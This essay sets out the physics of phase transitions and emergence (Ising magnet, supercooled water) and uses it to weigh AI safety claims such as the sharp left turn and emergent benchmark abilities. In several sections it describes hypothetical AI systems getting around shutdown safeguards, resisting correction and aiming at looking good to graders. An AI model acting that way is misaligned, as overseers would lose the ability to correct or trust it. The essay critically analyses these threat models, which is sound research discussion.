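# AI safety arguments that use the language of phase transitions and emergence

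## What physicists mean by a phase transition and by emergence

A phase transition is a change in a material from one state to another, such as water freezing or a magnet losing its magnetism when it gets hot enough. Emergence, a looser term, refers to properties that a large collection has but its individual parts lack. Some people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, expect a dangerous ability or a pattern of misbehaviour to appear abruptly, with little or no warning, as systems grow or train for longer. They call the expected change a phase transition, a critical point or a case of emergence.

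How much the physics adds to these arguments depends on how strictly they use it. Even if an AI system went through a phase transition in the physicist's sense, it is not obvious whether that would make a dangerous jump more or less predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. If the AI system had a similar threshold, somebody might calculate it beforehand, and the jump would be easier to prepare for than an ordinary unexplained one. But very pure water can also stay liquid far below its freezing point and then turn to ice at a moment nobody could have predicted.

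### A magnet, worked through

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is what an experimenter varies from outside, such as temperature or pressure. The order parameter is a measured quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. For a magnet, the usual control parameter is temperature, and the order parameter is the magnetisation, the degree to which the magnetic moments of its atoms point the same way. Physicists have to choose the order parameter, and the choice is not always obvious. Cugliandolo (2021), in *Advanced Statistical Physics*, notes that the choice is never unique, because any power of an order parameter is also an order parameter, and that some transitions have none.

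The standard model of a magnet is the Ising model, a lattice of N sites with a "spin" at each site that points either up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbouring spins have a lower energy when they agree, by an amount that a constant J sets. The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins. Heat works against agreement, and the free energy keeps the account between the two:

F = E − TS

Here E is the energy, T the temperature (in units of energy) and S the entropy, which grows with the number of arrangements available to the system. The magnet reaches equilibrium where F is lowest. At low temperatures the energy term dominates and the spins line up. As the temperature rises, the entropy term comes to dominate, and m falls to zero because disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones.

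Nobody has an exact solution for the three-dimensional lattice, but a crude approximation gives the right general picture. Mean-field theory replaces the neighbours of each spin by their average. If each spin has q neighbours, it then sits in an effective field Jqm, plus any field B from outside, and Tong (2017), in *Statistical Field Theory*, derives the condition m = tanh((B + Jqm)/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. With no outside field, and with Tc written for Jq, this becomes

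m = tanh(m Tc/T)

The unknown m appears on both sides of the equation, so a solution is a value that makes the two sides equal. Zero is always a solution. Whether there are others depends on the slope of the right-hand side at the origin, which is Tc/T. Above Tc the slope is less than one, so the curve meets the straight line for the left-hand side only at m = 0. Below Tc the slope is greater than one, so for positive m the curve starts above the line, then bends over and crosses it. This gives a positive solution and a matching negative one. The temperature Tc is the critical point. The positive solution is about 0.17 at 0.99 Tc, 0.53 at 0.9 Tc and 0.96 at half of Tc.

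These numbers show how steep a continuous change can be. The first one per cent of cooling below Tc produces a sixth of the full magnetisation. Someone who cooled the magnet from above Tc and recorded only m would see a series of zeros and then a rapid climb, which they could not have predicted by extrapolating from the zeros. They could have detected the approaching threshold well before the magnetisation changed by also applying a weak external field and measuring the response. That response, the susceptibility, grows as 1/(T − Tc) as the magnet cools towards Tc.

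The free energy explains the kink. Near Tc, and apart from a constant, the mean-field free energy per spin is approximately ½(T − Tc)m² + Tm⁴/12. Above Tc this function has a single valley at m = 0. Below Tc the first term turns negative, the bottom of the valley becomes a small hill, and a new valley opens on either side. The function changes smoothly with temperature, but its lowest point stays at m = 0 until the temperature falls below Tc, then abruptly starts to move away.

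Tong calls the mean-field approximation a guess, and it predicts critical temperatures with mixed accuracy. For a flat square lattice, where q is 4, it puts Tc at 4J, while the exact value is about 2.27J. For a single chain of spins, it predicts a transition at 2J, but the chain has no transition at any temperature above zero. A threshold derived from a simplified model may therefore not exist in the real system.

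### Infinite systems and real ones

Strictly speaking, a phase transition requires infinitely many particles, so no real object undergoes one. The equilibrium behaviour of a magnet follows from its partition function, a sum with one term, e^(−E/T), for every possible arrangement of the spins. The free energy is −T times the logarithm of that sum. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so any finite sum of them is smooth, and so is its logarithm. A magnet with N spins has 2^N terms, which is a finite number, so its magnetisation cannot have a true kink or jump. The curve can have one only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of particles goes to infinity at constant density. The mean-field calculation implicitly used that limit by considering only the lowest point of the free energy. Physicists found this idea hard to accept. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in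 *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, recall that Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote in 1937 at a meeting in memory of van der Waals.

Taken literally, the result seems absurd, because water does boil and freeze. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) spells out the consequence that, for a finite number of particles, the change from water to ice differs only in degree from the change from cold water to lukewarm. The usual reply is that 10²³ particles are close enough to infinity. The transition is still rounded rather than perfectly sharp, but over a range of temperatures too narrow for experiments on ordinary samples to resolve. This reply works for a kettle of water but doesn't help with smaller systems, where someone has to say how large is large enough.

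One proposal is that a finite system undergoes a transition at a given temperature if its infinite version does. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, object that four spins in a square would then have a phase transition, which no working physicist would accept. In their account, finite systems have an "incipient singularity", a steep slope or a tall peak that would become a true break if the system grew without end. They conclude that one can never establish an incipient singularity with certainty from a system of a single size, only by comparing systems of different sizes. A minority of physicists have tried to define transitions without the infinite limit, but comparing sizes is standard practice in simulation work.

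Steepness at one system size is not enough to identify a phase transition. A single spin in an outside field B at temperature T has an average value of tanh(B/T), which is a gentle S-curve when T is large and a very steep one when T is small. A million spins that do not interact have the same average per spin, so they have no phase transition, however steep the curve is. If N spins are instead locked together so that they can only flip as a block, their average per spin is tanh(NB/T), and the range of field over which the block flips shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Real magnets below Tc lie between these extremes, but like the locked block, they reverse more sharply as they get bigger.

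Near a continuous transition, the theory also gives the rates at which finite-size effects change as the system grows. In a finite magnet, the susceptibility has a rounded peak where the infinite magnet would have an infinite one. On the flat square lattice, the exponents in Cugliandolo's notes imply that doubling the side length halves the width of the peak, halves its distance from the true Tc and makes it about 3.4 times as high. Physicists can locate the threshold itself using the Binder parameter, U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the angle brackets stand for averages. In a large system, U is close to 0 when the spins are disordered and close to 2/3 when they are aligned. As the system grows, U falls above Tc and rises below it, so the curves for different sizes cross near the critical point. Simulations of lattices with 32 to 162 spins on a side put Tc at 2.2690J by this method, against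 an exact value of 2.2692J. Quite small systems can therefore be used to locate the threshold of an infinite one, if the right quantity is measured at several sizes.

### Jumps, and states that outlast their threshold

As the magnet cools, its magnetisation grows from zero without a jump. Physicists call such a transition continuous, or second-order. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. The same magnet also undergoes a first-order transition when it is held at 0.9 Tc and an external field is changed slowly from negative to positive. Its equilibrium magnetisation jumps from −0.53 to +0.53 as the field passes zero.

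The magnet does not necessarily follow at that moment. With the field slightly positive, the free energy still has two valleys. The positive one is now deeper, but the magnet is still in the negative one, and a random fluctuation has to carry it over the hill between them. Until that happens, the old state is metastable, which means it is stable against small disturbances but is not the state of lowest free energy. It is certain to disappear only when the field is strong enough to flatten the hill, at the spinodal point. In the mean-field magnet at 0.9 Tc, that takes a field of about 0.02 Tc. Between −0.02 Tc and +0.02 Tc, the magnetisation can have either sign, depending on the field's earlier values, and this dependence on history is called hysteresis.

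Water is a more familiar example, with a surprisingly wide gap between the temperatures at which it freezes and melts. *An improved approach for measuring immersion freezing in large droplets* reports that 5-microlitre droplets of purified water, cooled at one degree a minute, did not freeze until about −28 to −30 °C. When warmed, the frozen droplets melted at 0.5 to 1 °C. Over a range of almost thirty degrees, then, temperature alone does not determine whether such a droplet is liquid or solid. Smaller droplets stay liquid at even lower temperatures. Micron-sized ones with nothing in them for ice to form on freeze at around −38 °C, according to *The study of atmospheric ice-nucleating particles via microfluidically generated droplets*, and liquid water also persists in clouds at −35 °C.

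The metastable state ends through nucleation, in which a small region of the new phase forms, reaches a critical size and then grows quickly. A speck of dust or even a slight disturbance may be enough to start it. *Experimental study on the freezing process of water droplets* describes how a droplet's temperature rises rapidly back towards the melting point once freezing begins. Someone who knows the threshold exactly may therefore still not know when the change will come. Freezing becomes possible at water's freezing point, but when it happens depends on impurities, chance and the rate of cooling.

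Continuous and first-order transitions also differ in how much warning precedes them. As a system nears a continuous transition, its fluctuations extend over larger distances and it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a slowdown physicists call critical slowing down. At a first-order transition, the range of the fluctuations stays finite, and water at 1 °C shows little sign that it is about to freeze. Comparing a change in an AI system to a phase transition is therefore not very informative without specifying which kind.

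### Emergence

Physicists' use of the word "emergence" owes a great deal to *More Is Different*, a short essay by Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same few fundamental laws. But he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could rebuild the world from them. His best evidence was superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance. Physicists took thirty years to explain it after they had all the laws they needed.

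Anderson's opening example is a molecule. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and the nitrogen passes through the base and back some 30 billion times a second, so that on average the molecule favours neither side, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride invert at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms keeps its handedness permanently. The asymmetry appears gradually as the molecules get larger. Anderson spoke of mathematically sharp phase transitions only in the limit of very large systems. He did write that a crystal displays its new symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably", a phrase that would fit into a present-day warning about AI, but his argument is mainly about how hard it is to work out the behaviour of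 the whole from the laws of the parts.

Later definitions mostly leave out suddenness. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description of it becomes possible and still predicts what it does. Their example is fluid dynamics, which uses a few bulk quantities and ignores the position and momentum of every molecule. They state that there is "no requirement for discontinuity", and they complain that people writing about language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text, use "emergence" for surprising or sudden jumps in test scores. The complaint is partly about vocabulary, and a field may define its words as it likes. But the word becomes a problem when it gives a jump in a score the prestige of Anderson's idea without any new description of the system.

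McKenzie (2025), in the long review *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty: the whole has a property that its parts do not. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany novelty, but nobody has shown that either is necessary or sufficient for it. Boiling is discontinuous but produces no novelty. The density drops abruptly when water turns to steam, but a gas differs from a liquid only quantitatively, and water can change from one to the other without a jump by going around its critical point, at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Glasses show novelty without discontinuity, since they acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool.

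Philosophers further divide emergence into weak and strong, a distinction McKenzie takes from David Chalmers. Weakly emergent properties can in principle be derived from the parts and their interactions, however hard that is in practice, while strongly emergent properties cannot. The magnet's transition is weakly emergent, since it follows from the rules for single spins once N goes to infinity. Butterfield and Bouatta argue more generally that behaviour can be new and robust compared with that of the parts and still be deducible from a theory of the parts. They extend an argument that Butterfield had illustrated with four examples in *Less is Different* (2011). If they are right, the physics of phase transitions does not support the claim that the abilities of a large AI system are unpredictable in principle. It supports at most the weaker claim that nobody has yet derived them, and Anderson's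 thirty years suggest that this can remain true for a long time.

### Sharp, unforeseen, dangerous

Safety arguments that use this vocabulary tend to conflate the claims that a change will be sharp, that nobody can foresee it, and that it will be dangerous. Often the reasoning is that an ability will appear suddenly, so no one will see it coming, so the damage will be done before anyone can react. Each of these two inferences needs its own additional premise.

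Sharpness and unpredictability are different properties. The melting of ice is both sharp and predictable. So is the loss of magnetism on the square lattice, where Lars Onsager's exact solution gives the critical point to any desired precision. A chaotic system such as the weather follows smooth equations, but long-range forecasts fail because small errors in the starting point grow. A property can also go unforeseen because nobody has worked it out yet. McKenzie treats whether a property can be deduced from the parts as a separate question from whether anyone deduced it before experiments revealed it. Most new states of matter surprised theorists who already knew all the relevant laws, though there are exceptions, such as Bose–Einstein condensates in dilute gases. Better theory can remove this kind of surprise, because it depends on the state of the theory at the time.

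Whether a change is dangerous does not depend on whether it is abrupt or unexpected. The onset of superconductivity was both, and it harmed no one. Carbon monoxide from a faulty heater kills people, even though it builds up in a closed room at a steady, easily calculated rate. Similarly, showing that an AI system has undergone a phase transition would not show that it had become harmful, and a smooth, well-forecast improvement in some ability could be very harmful.

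The physics suggests five tests for any claim that a change in an AI system is, or will be, a phase transition that affects safety. Four are about the transition and one is about the harm.

1. There is a known control parameter. Somebody can name the quantity that varies, such as the amount of training data or computing power, and can vary it while holding other things steady. "As AI gets more advanced" does not qualify, because too many things change at once.

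2. The order parameter was fixed in advance. With enough scores to choose from, one of them will probably show a kink somewhere, so the choice has to come before the look at the data. The quantity should also be zero, or at the level of chance, on one side of the threshold.

3. The change sharpens with system size. This is the test that separates a transition from a merely steep curve, and it takes measurements at several sizes. A million spins that ignore one another fail it, however steep their common curve.

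4. Somebody predicted the threshold beforehand, from a theory or from smaller systems, as the crossing curves of the Binder parameter allow for the magnet. A threshold read off after the event is a description. For a first-order change the prediction should also allow for the old state to persist past the threshold.

5. The danger follows by a separate argument. It has to say what the system does in its new state, who comes to harm and why people could not respond in time. The word "transition" supplies none of this.

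## The sharp left turn

The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In his June 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicted that an AI system would one day become competent in many fields that nobody had trained it for, and that its alignment would fail to keep up. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. Soares does not use the term "phase transition", though it seems to fit the change he describes, which is sharp, hard to foresee and dangerous. He bases his argument on the image of a valley and one historical precedent.

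### A valley with a free direction

Soares illustrates the prediction with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in video games and simulations. At first, the systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as accurately as any others. Then one system starts to reason well in fields far outside its training. What it learned about judging situations accurately still works in those fields, but what it learned about accepting shutdown does not.

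His explanation is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. An AI can learn the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making effective plans from very different tasks, because the lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and to pebbles. But the well doesn't determine what goal this thinking serves, and Soares sees no comparable well that would draw the goal towards the one the developers want.

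He also thinks that sliding into the well breaks safeguards that used to work. A system that is good at planning will notice that staying on helps it achieve almost any goal, whether or not its developers intended that goal. This gives it a reason to get around any habit of accepting shutdown it learned in training.

An attractor determines where a system ends up, but the system may move towards it slowly. The argument for suddenness comes from the precedent of human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success, and that of their relatives, in passing on their genes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they used condoms to avoid having children. Their abilities, however, extended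 to tasks they had not been selected for, such as building rockets to reach the Moon. Soares adds that the new species "sharply kinked" the curves for what animals can do, such as how fast and how high they fly and how much they can carry. He does not have recursive self-improvement in mind, in which an AI redesigns itself, since humans outstripped the other animals without it.

How sudden a jump in capabilities looks depends on the timescale. The 44 years between the first powered flight in 1903 and the first supersonic flight in 1947 are an instant in the history of a species, but they gave governments time to set up aviation authorities and learn from many crashes. A sharp left turn in AI would catch people unprepared only if it happened faster than the people supervising the AI could respond, and the evolutionary record cannot show that it would.

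### The optional phase transition

The physical term "phase transition" appeared two months later, in August 2022, when Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, broke the argument into separate claims. The main ones are that an AI's capabilities will generalise to many domains, that alignment techniques which used to work will fail during the change, and that humans will be unable to intervene. They also listed two optional claims that would raise the risk. The first is that capabilities in different domains generalise at the same time, and the second, Claim 1b, is that they do so in a "discrete phase transition" rather than continuously.

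One can therefore reject the phase transition and keep the rest of the argument. In a later comment, one of the four noted that a broader account of AI risk, which they regard as a consensus view, needs neither optional claim. Claim 1b also departs from physics by treating a phase transition as the opposite of continuous change. A magnet can lose its magnetisation continuously as it warms, and physicists still call this a phase transition. The group had in mind something closer to a first-order transition.

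They attribute the jump to a capability overhang, a stock of abilities that a system has but cannot yet use. The system improves steadily at many skills, but the lack of one skill holds back its performance in most domains until something supplies it. That might be situational awareness, meaning that the system understands what it is and how people train and use it, and can plan with that knowledge. It might also be a well-chosen prompt. A prompt can bring out abilities that a model already has without changing its internal settings, so safety methods that work by adjusting those settings would never be used.

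A bottleneck of this kind can explain a large jump in success. Suppose a task requires ten skills, each of which succeeds or fails independently, so the chance of completing the task is the product of the ten chances. If nine of the skills work half the time and the tenth works 5 per cent of the time, the system completes the task about once in ten thousand attempts. When the nine improve to 95 per cent and the tenth stays at 5 per cent, success rises only to 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 3 per cent, and the system still looks almost useless. If the tenth skill also improves to 95 per cent, success rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

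Someone who recorded only completed tasks would have seen very little before the leap, but measuring the tenth skill would have given a different view of it. With the other nine skills fixed, the chance of success is 0.63 times the tenth, so if that skill improves evenly over a year, success does too. The bottleneck only passes on a jump in one skill to everything that depends on it, so anyone who expects an abrupt change for this reason has to explain why the missing skill itself would arrive abruptly. That is easy to believe of a prompt, which arrives all at once, and harder to believe of situational awareness, which can come in degrees.

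A tester could detect the overhang before the system acquires the tenth skill. If a person carries out the tenth step instead, success goes from 3 to 63 per cent, and the difference shows how much the missing skill was limiting the system. Similarly, a weak external field can reveal that a magnet is approaching its threshold while its magnetisation is still zero. But the tester has to know which skill is missing, and nobody has a complete list of the skills that a dangerous task requires.

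### Which way the magnet points

The free parameter also has a counterpart in the magnet, though this is an extrapolation from Soares's picture and not a comparison he draws. Without an outside field, cooling the magnet below Tc determines how strongly the spins align but not whether they point up or down. In a magnet whose spins can point anywhere in space, the entire direction is free. On this reading, an AI's capability corresponds to the strength of the magnetisation and its goal to the direction.

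The direction of a mean-field magnet is easy to influence before it has settled. At twice the critical temperature, Tc, a field of 0.001 Tc produces a magnetisation of only about 0.001, but at Tc the same field produces about 0.14. If the magnet then cools slowly with the field in place, it ends up pointing in the field's direction. Reversing it at 0.9 Tc takes an opposing field of about 0.02 Tc, twenty times as strong as the original field, and reversing it at half of Tc takes about 0.27 Tc.

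This weakens one step in the case for expecting failure, because the goal need not be arbitrary even if nothing in the well determines it. Training also influences the goal, through the human writing that a model learns from and the rewards that developers give for helpful behaviour, and a slight influence may be enough if it is present before the transition. But a magnet also follows stray fields that the experimenter forgot about. Similarly, developers who reward answers that look good to a grader may get a system that aims at looking good. Going by the numbers for reversing the magnet, a mistake made before the transition would probably be very hard to correct afterwards.

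The comparison with a magnet does not hold for shutdown. Up and down are equivalent for a magnet in zero field. But if every good planner has a reason to avoid shutdown, the possible directions are not equivalent, because that reason acts like a built-in field pointing away from the safeguard. Whether alignment survives would then depend on whether this pull is stronger than the pull toward alignment, which the physics cannot settle. The comparison therefore counts against inferring that an unconstrained goal will be a bad one, but it does not affect the argument from incentives.

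### Whether evolution is a precedent

In April 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that the human case had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn much faster than evolution changes their genes, but almost everything they learn dies with them. Pope assumes that a brain updates twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. In his account, culture made the difference by letting humans pass on some of what they learned. He estimates that even if only one part in ten thousand survives into the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

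In Pope's account, brains improved smoothly, and the sharp rise in human capabilities came when culture let people pass on learning that had previously been lost at death. This is a bottleneck of the kind that Krakovna's group described, with a huge overhang behind it. Pope objects that AI developers have no such overhang to release. They put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep what it produces, whereas evolution ran billions of learning steps, deleted the result and kept only a slight change to the design. He also rejects the lesson about goals. Modern people who use contraception have brains that did their learning in the modern world, so he thinks they and ancestral humans are better compared to two separate training runs on different data than to one system that went astray in new surroundings.

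*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* keeps a biological analogy but compares training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. The change matters because breeders can look at each generation and select for the temperament they want, whereas no one guided natural selection toward a goal.

Pope accepts that progress could be rapid, for instance if AI systems take over AI research or collect their own training data, but he expects alignment techniques to keep working. He lists eight techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that hardly any of the advances would seriously interfere with any of the techniques. He proposes testing this by pairing techniques with advances at random and trying them together. This is a good proposal, and one of the few in this debate that could be carried out now. But the advances on his list are improvements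 such as better use of computer memory, and techniques that still work after those might fail when a system starts to reason in a new way.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but defends the idea of a sharp left turn on other grounds. He thinks Pope has explained only how humans transmit ideas, while progress also depends on judging which ideas are good and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside, because they can tell whether an idea is coherent. People can do the same in law, business or military strategy, where no computer program can check the answer. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the arrival of AI systems that learn in this open-ended way by themselves.

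In January 2025 Byrnes argued that no publicly available model taught itself to any significant degree, because the models could not permanently revise their knowledge based on their own conclusions. Success in mathematics would not by itself prove him wrong, because proof-checking software can judge the model's work there. Such success would not show how well these systems could teach themselves military strategy.

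Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain and its innate drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago and then leaves. When she returns today, people have the same brains and drives, but now also have ice cream, video games and hormonal contraceptives. Through their own learning, they have changed their circumstances so much that the old drives lead to behaviour she would never have predicted. Byrnes expects the developers of self-teaching AI to be surprised in a similar way.

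Byrnes attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge the opposing view that people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that has absorbed human preferences would therefore have guidance about actions it cannot yet take. Byrnes doubts that such preferences would keep guiding a system that repeatedly revises its concepts and discovers new options. He concedes that developers, unlike Ev, can supervise what they have made, and calls this a big difference, but he does not expect humans to stay closely involved for long. He concedes more about speed, betting that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He fears mainly that people will waste the time.

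### Whether anyone would see it coming

Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, two AI safety researchers, argued in September 2022 that there might be advance warning. They looked at seven language-model tests on which small models did badly and larger ones suddenly did well, a pattern known as an emergent ability. The probability the models gave to the correct answer had risen smoothly with model size. Perez and Nanda proposed tracking dangerous tendencies the same way, by recording the probability a model gives to, say, a power-seeking answer while it is still unlikely to choose it. They soon added that this might show whether a behaviour would appear, but not exactly when.

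Readers soon pointed out gaps. One asked where on a smooth curve the jump was supposed to happen, and objected that Perez and Nanda had shown such curves only for tests with a jump. If the curves look just as smooth for tests on which models never improve, they can't be used to predict jumps. Another reader cited a case in which the probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together and diverged only when training used more than about 10²² operations, so below that point the rise didn't reflect a growing preference for the right answer. A third asked what one should measure to foresee a model hacking the firmware of the processors it runs on. A more sympathetic reader was willing to predict that a forecaster who saw only the smaller models' results could anticipate the jumps, and noted that this would be fairly easy to test.

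Even a reliable version of the method might not persuade Soares. He expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn and falsely reassure people, so he would also predict a falling probability of power-seeking answers. This makes his position hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this criticism of his later work. Soares had raised the objection himself in 2022 and replied that he was only naming in advance some findings he would not count as evidence. He also said that he might change his mind if we gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a turn. He did not specify the thresholds and hoped to recognise them when he saw them. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but without a stated threshold nobody can say how much that should count against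 him.

Good alignment scores do little to settle whether a sharp left turn is coming. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic described its Claude Mythos model as its best-aligned so far and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk, as Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. If Soares's theory is right, we should expect to see this before a sharp left turn. Anthropic gave a more ordinary explanation, which is that an expert mountain guide can expose clients to more danger than a novice does because people hire the expert for harder climbs. But in the passage reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the company limited its praise to the dimensions it could measure, and Soares is worried about what lies outside them.

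### What a gradual change would leave standing

By 2025 Soares no longer relied on the change being sudden. That year he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, answers its title question with "Probably". The evidence is again the human brain, which is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but otherwise similar, and is the product of many small steps. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that a mix of factors may have had to become good enough before the combination worked, as in the ten-skill bottleneck. But they write that the speed of the change does not affect the outcome. Thresholds matter to them because people who wait for obvious signs of danger may have little time left.

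Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought that its argument depended on a sudden explosion of intelligence, and that continuous progress would give people more than one attempt at alignment. Max Harms of MIRI rejects both points in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers have learned a great deal from earlier space missions, but they still get only one chance. Harms grants that work on weaker AI systems is useful and that going slowly helps, but he does not think this amounts to experience with a system that can take over the world.

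*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. How much they can learn depends on how fast capabilities rise. If the rise takes several years, researchers can study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, find out which alignment methods are starting to fail, and perhaps use those systems to develop better methods. If it takes a week, they can do very little of this. Other parts of Soares's argument, if correct, apply at any speed. A system whose planning improved slowly would still have a reason to avoid shutdown, and the improvement would not by itself point the system at the right goal.

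The timing of a sharp left turn matters as well as its speed. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, considers a turn near human-level ability dangerous because researchers would have had no chance to study deceptive behaviour in practice, whereas an equally abrupt turn in a much weaker system could give them that chance. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book does not settle which to expect. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open.

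*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. People care about whether a system can do a particular job, and that can change quickly even if its underlying skill rises slowly. Anthropic's coding models, for example, went from fairly useful in February 2025 to transforming software work in November, without any obvious break in method. A lag in one dangerous ability isn't reassuring either, because the others keep improving in the meantime and will be stronger when the missing one arrives.

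Another of its examples is chess, where engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 per cent ten years later. By the standard Elo formula, going from a 90 per cent expected score to 10 per cent takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at 50 points a year, so engines must have improved faster than average in that decade. Either way, a change that takes ten or fifteen years is not very sudden, and anyone who plotted the ratings could have estimated its date well ahead. A dangerous ability, such as outwitting a government, might give less warning, because nobody keeps ratings for it comparable to the decades of ratings in chess.

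### The five tests

On present evidence, the sharp left turn does not qualify as a phase transition, partly because it has no known control parameter. Soares writes of pushing systems "far enough" but doesn't say along which scale. Krakovna's group raises a more definite possibility, that a model with lasting memory might accumulate knowledge until it reaches a critical point. Developers could at least vary the size of that memory while keeping the rest of the system the same.

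Nobody has specified an order parameter either. A fair test would need separate measures of a system's performance and conduct in fields outside its training, both chosen before anyone saw the results. Without them, almost any surprising advance or failure of alignment could be counted as the turn.

Human evolution is a single case, so it cannot show whether the change would be steeper in a larger system. The bottleneck gives no reason to expect a steeper change, because success in the example stays proportional to the tenth skill however large the model is, and the skills do not reinforce one another as neighbouring spins do.

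In their supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky write that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close AI systems have come to them. Even finding one might not be enough to predict when the turn will happen. If a chance prompt can release an overhang, the system is like very pure water below its freezing point, which freezes when the first speck of dust falls in. But testers can deliberately look for such a prompt.

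Danger is the only claim for which Soares gives the separate argument that the tests require. He argues that a system with an unintended goal would have a reason to resist correction, and that mastering a field such as bioengineering would give it the means to do great harm. Pope and Millidge dispute the premise that alignment would fail to generalise when capabilities do. The speed of the change would not settle whether they are right.

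## Benchmark scores that jump as models grow

Some warnings about sudden change start from language models' existing test scores, whereas the sharp left turn is a prediction that nobody has data on. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

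### Flat, then steep

Most of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" use few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved problems in its prompt before solving a new one, without further training. The paper measures scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose similarly at about 10²³. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 topics, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better.

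A vocabulary test called Word in Context shows how a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a different kind of model of about the same size. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a design broadly similar to GPT-3's and about eight times the compute.

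Wei and colleagues took their general definition of emergence from an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, who had based it on Anderson's *More Is Different*. Under this definition, emergence happens when a quantitative change in a system causes a qualitative change in its behaviour. Wei and colleagues also call the rise in a score a phase transition, which they define as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. This makes surprise part of the definition, so the magnet would not have a phase transition, because simulations of small lattices reveal its threshold.

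The abilities that Wei and colleagues list appear at very different scales. Writing out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the ability tested by Word in Context appeared only at 2.5 × 10²⁴, some 28,000 times as many. Unlike a substance's melting point, the threshold for a single ability can also change depending on how the model was trained. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got a similar effect with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and better architecture as possible reasons for such shifts, and say they do not claim that any ability requires a specific scale.

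### Smooth loss and the argument for preparing early

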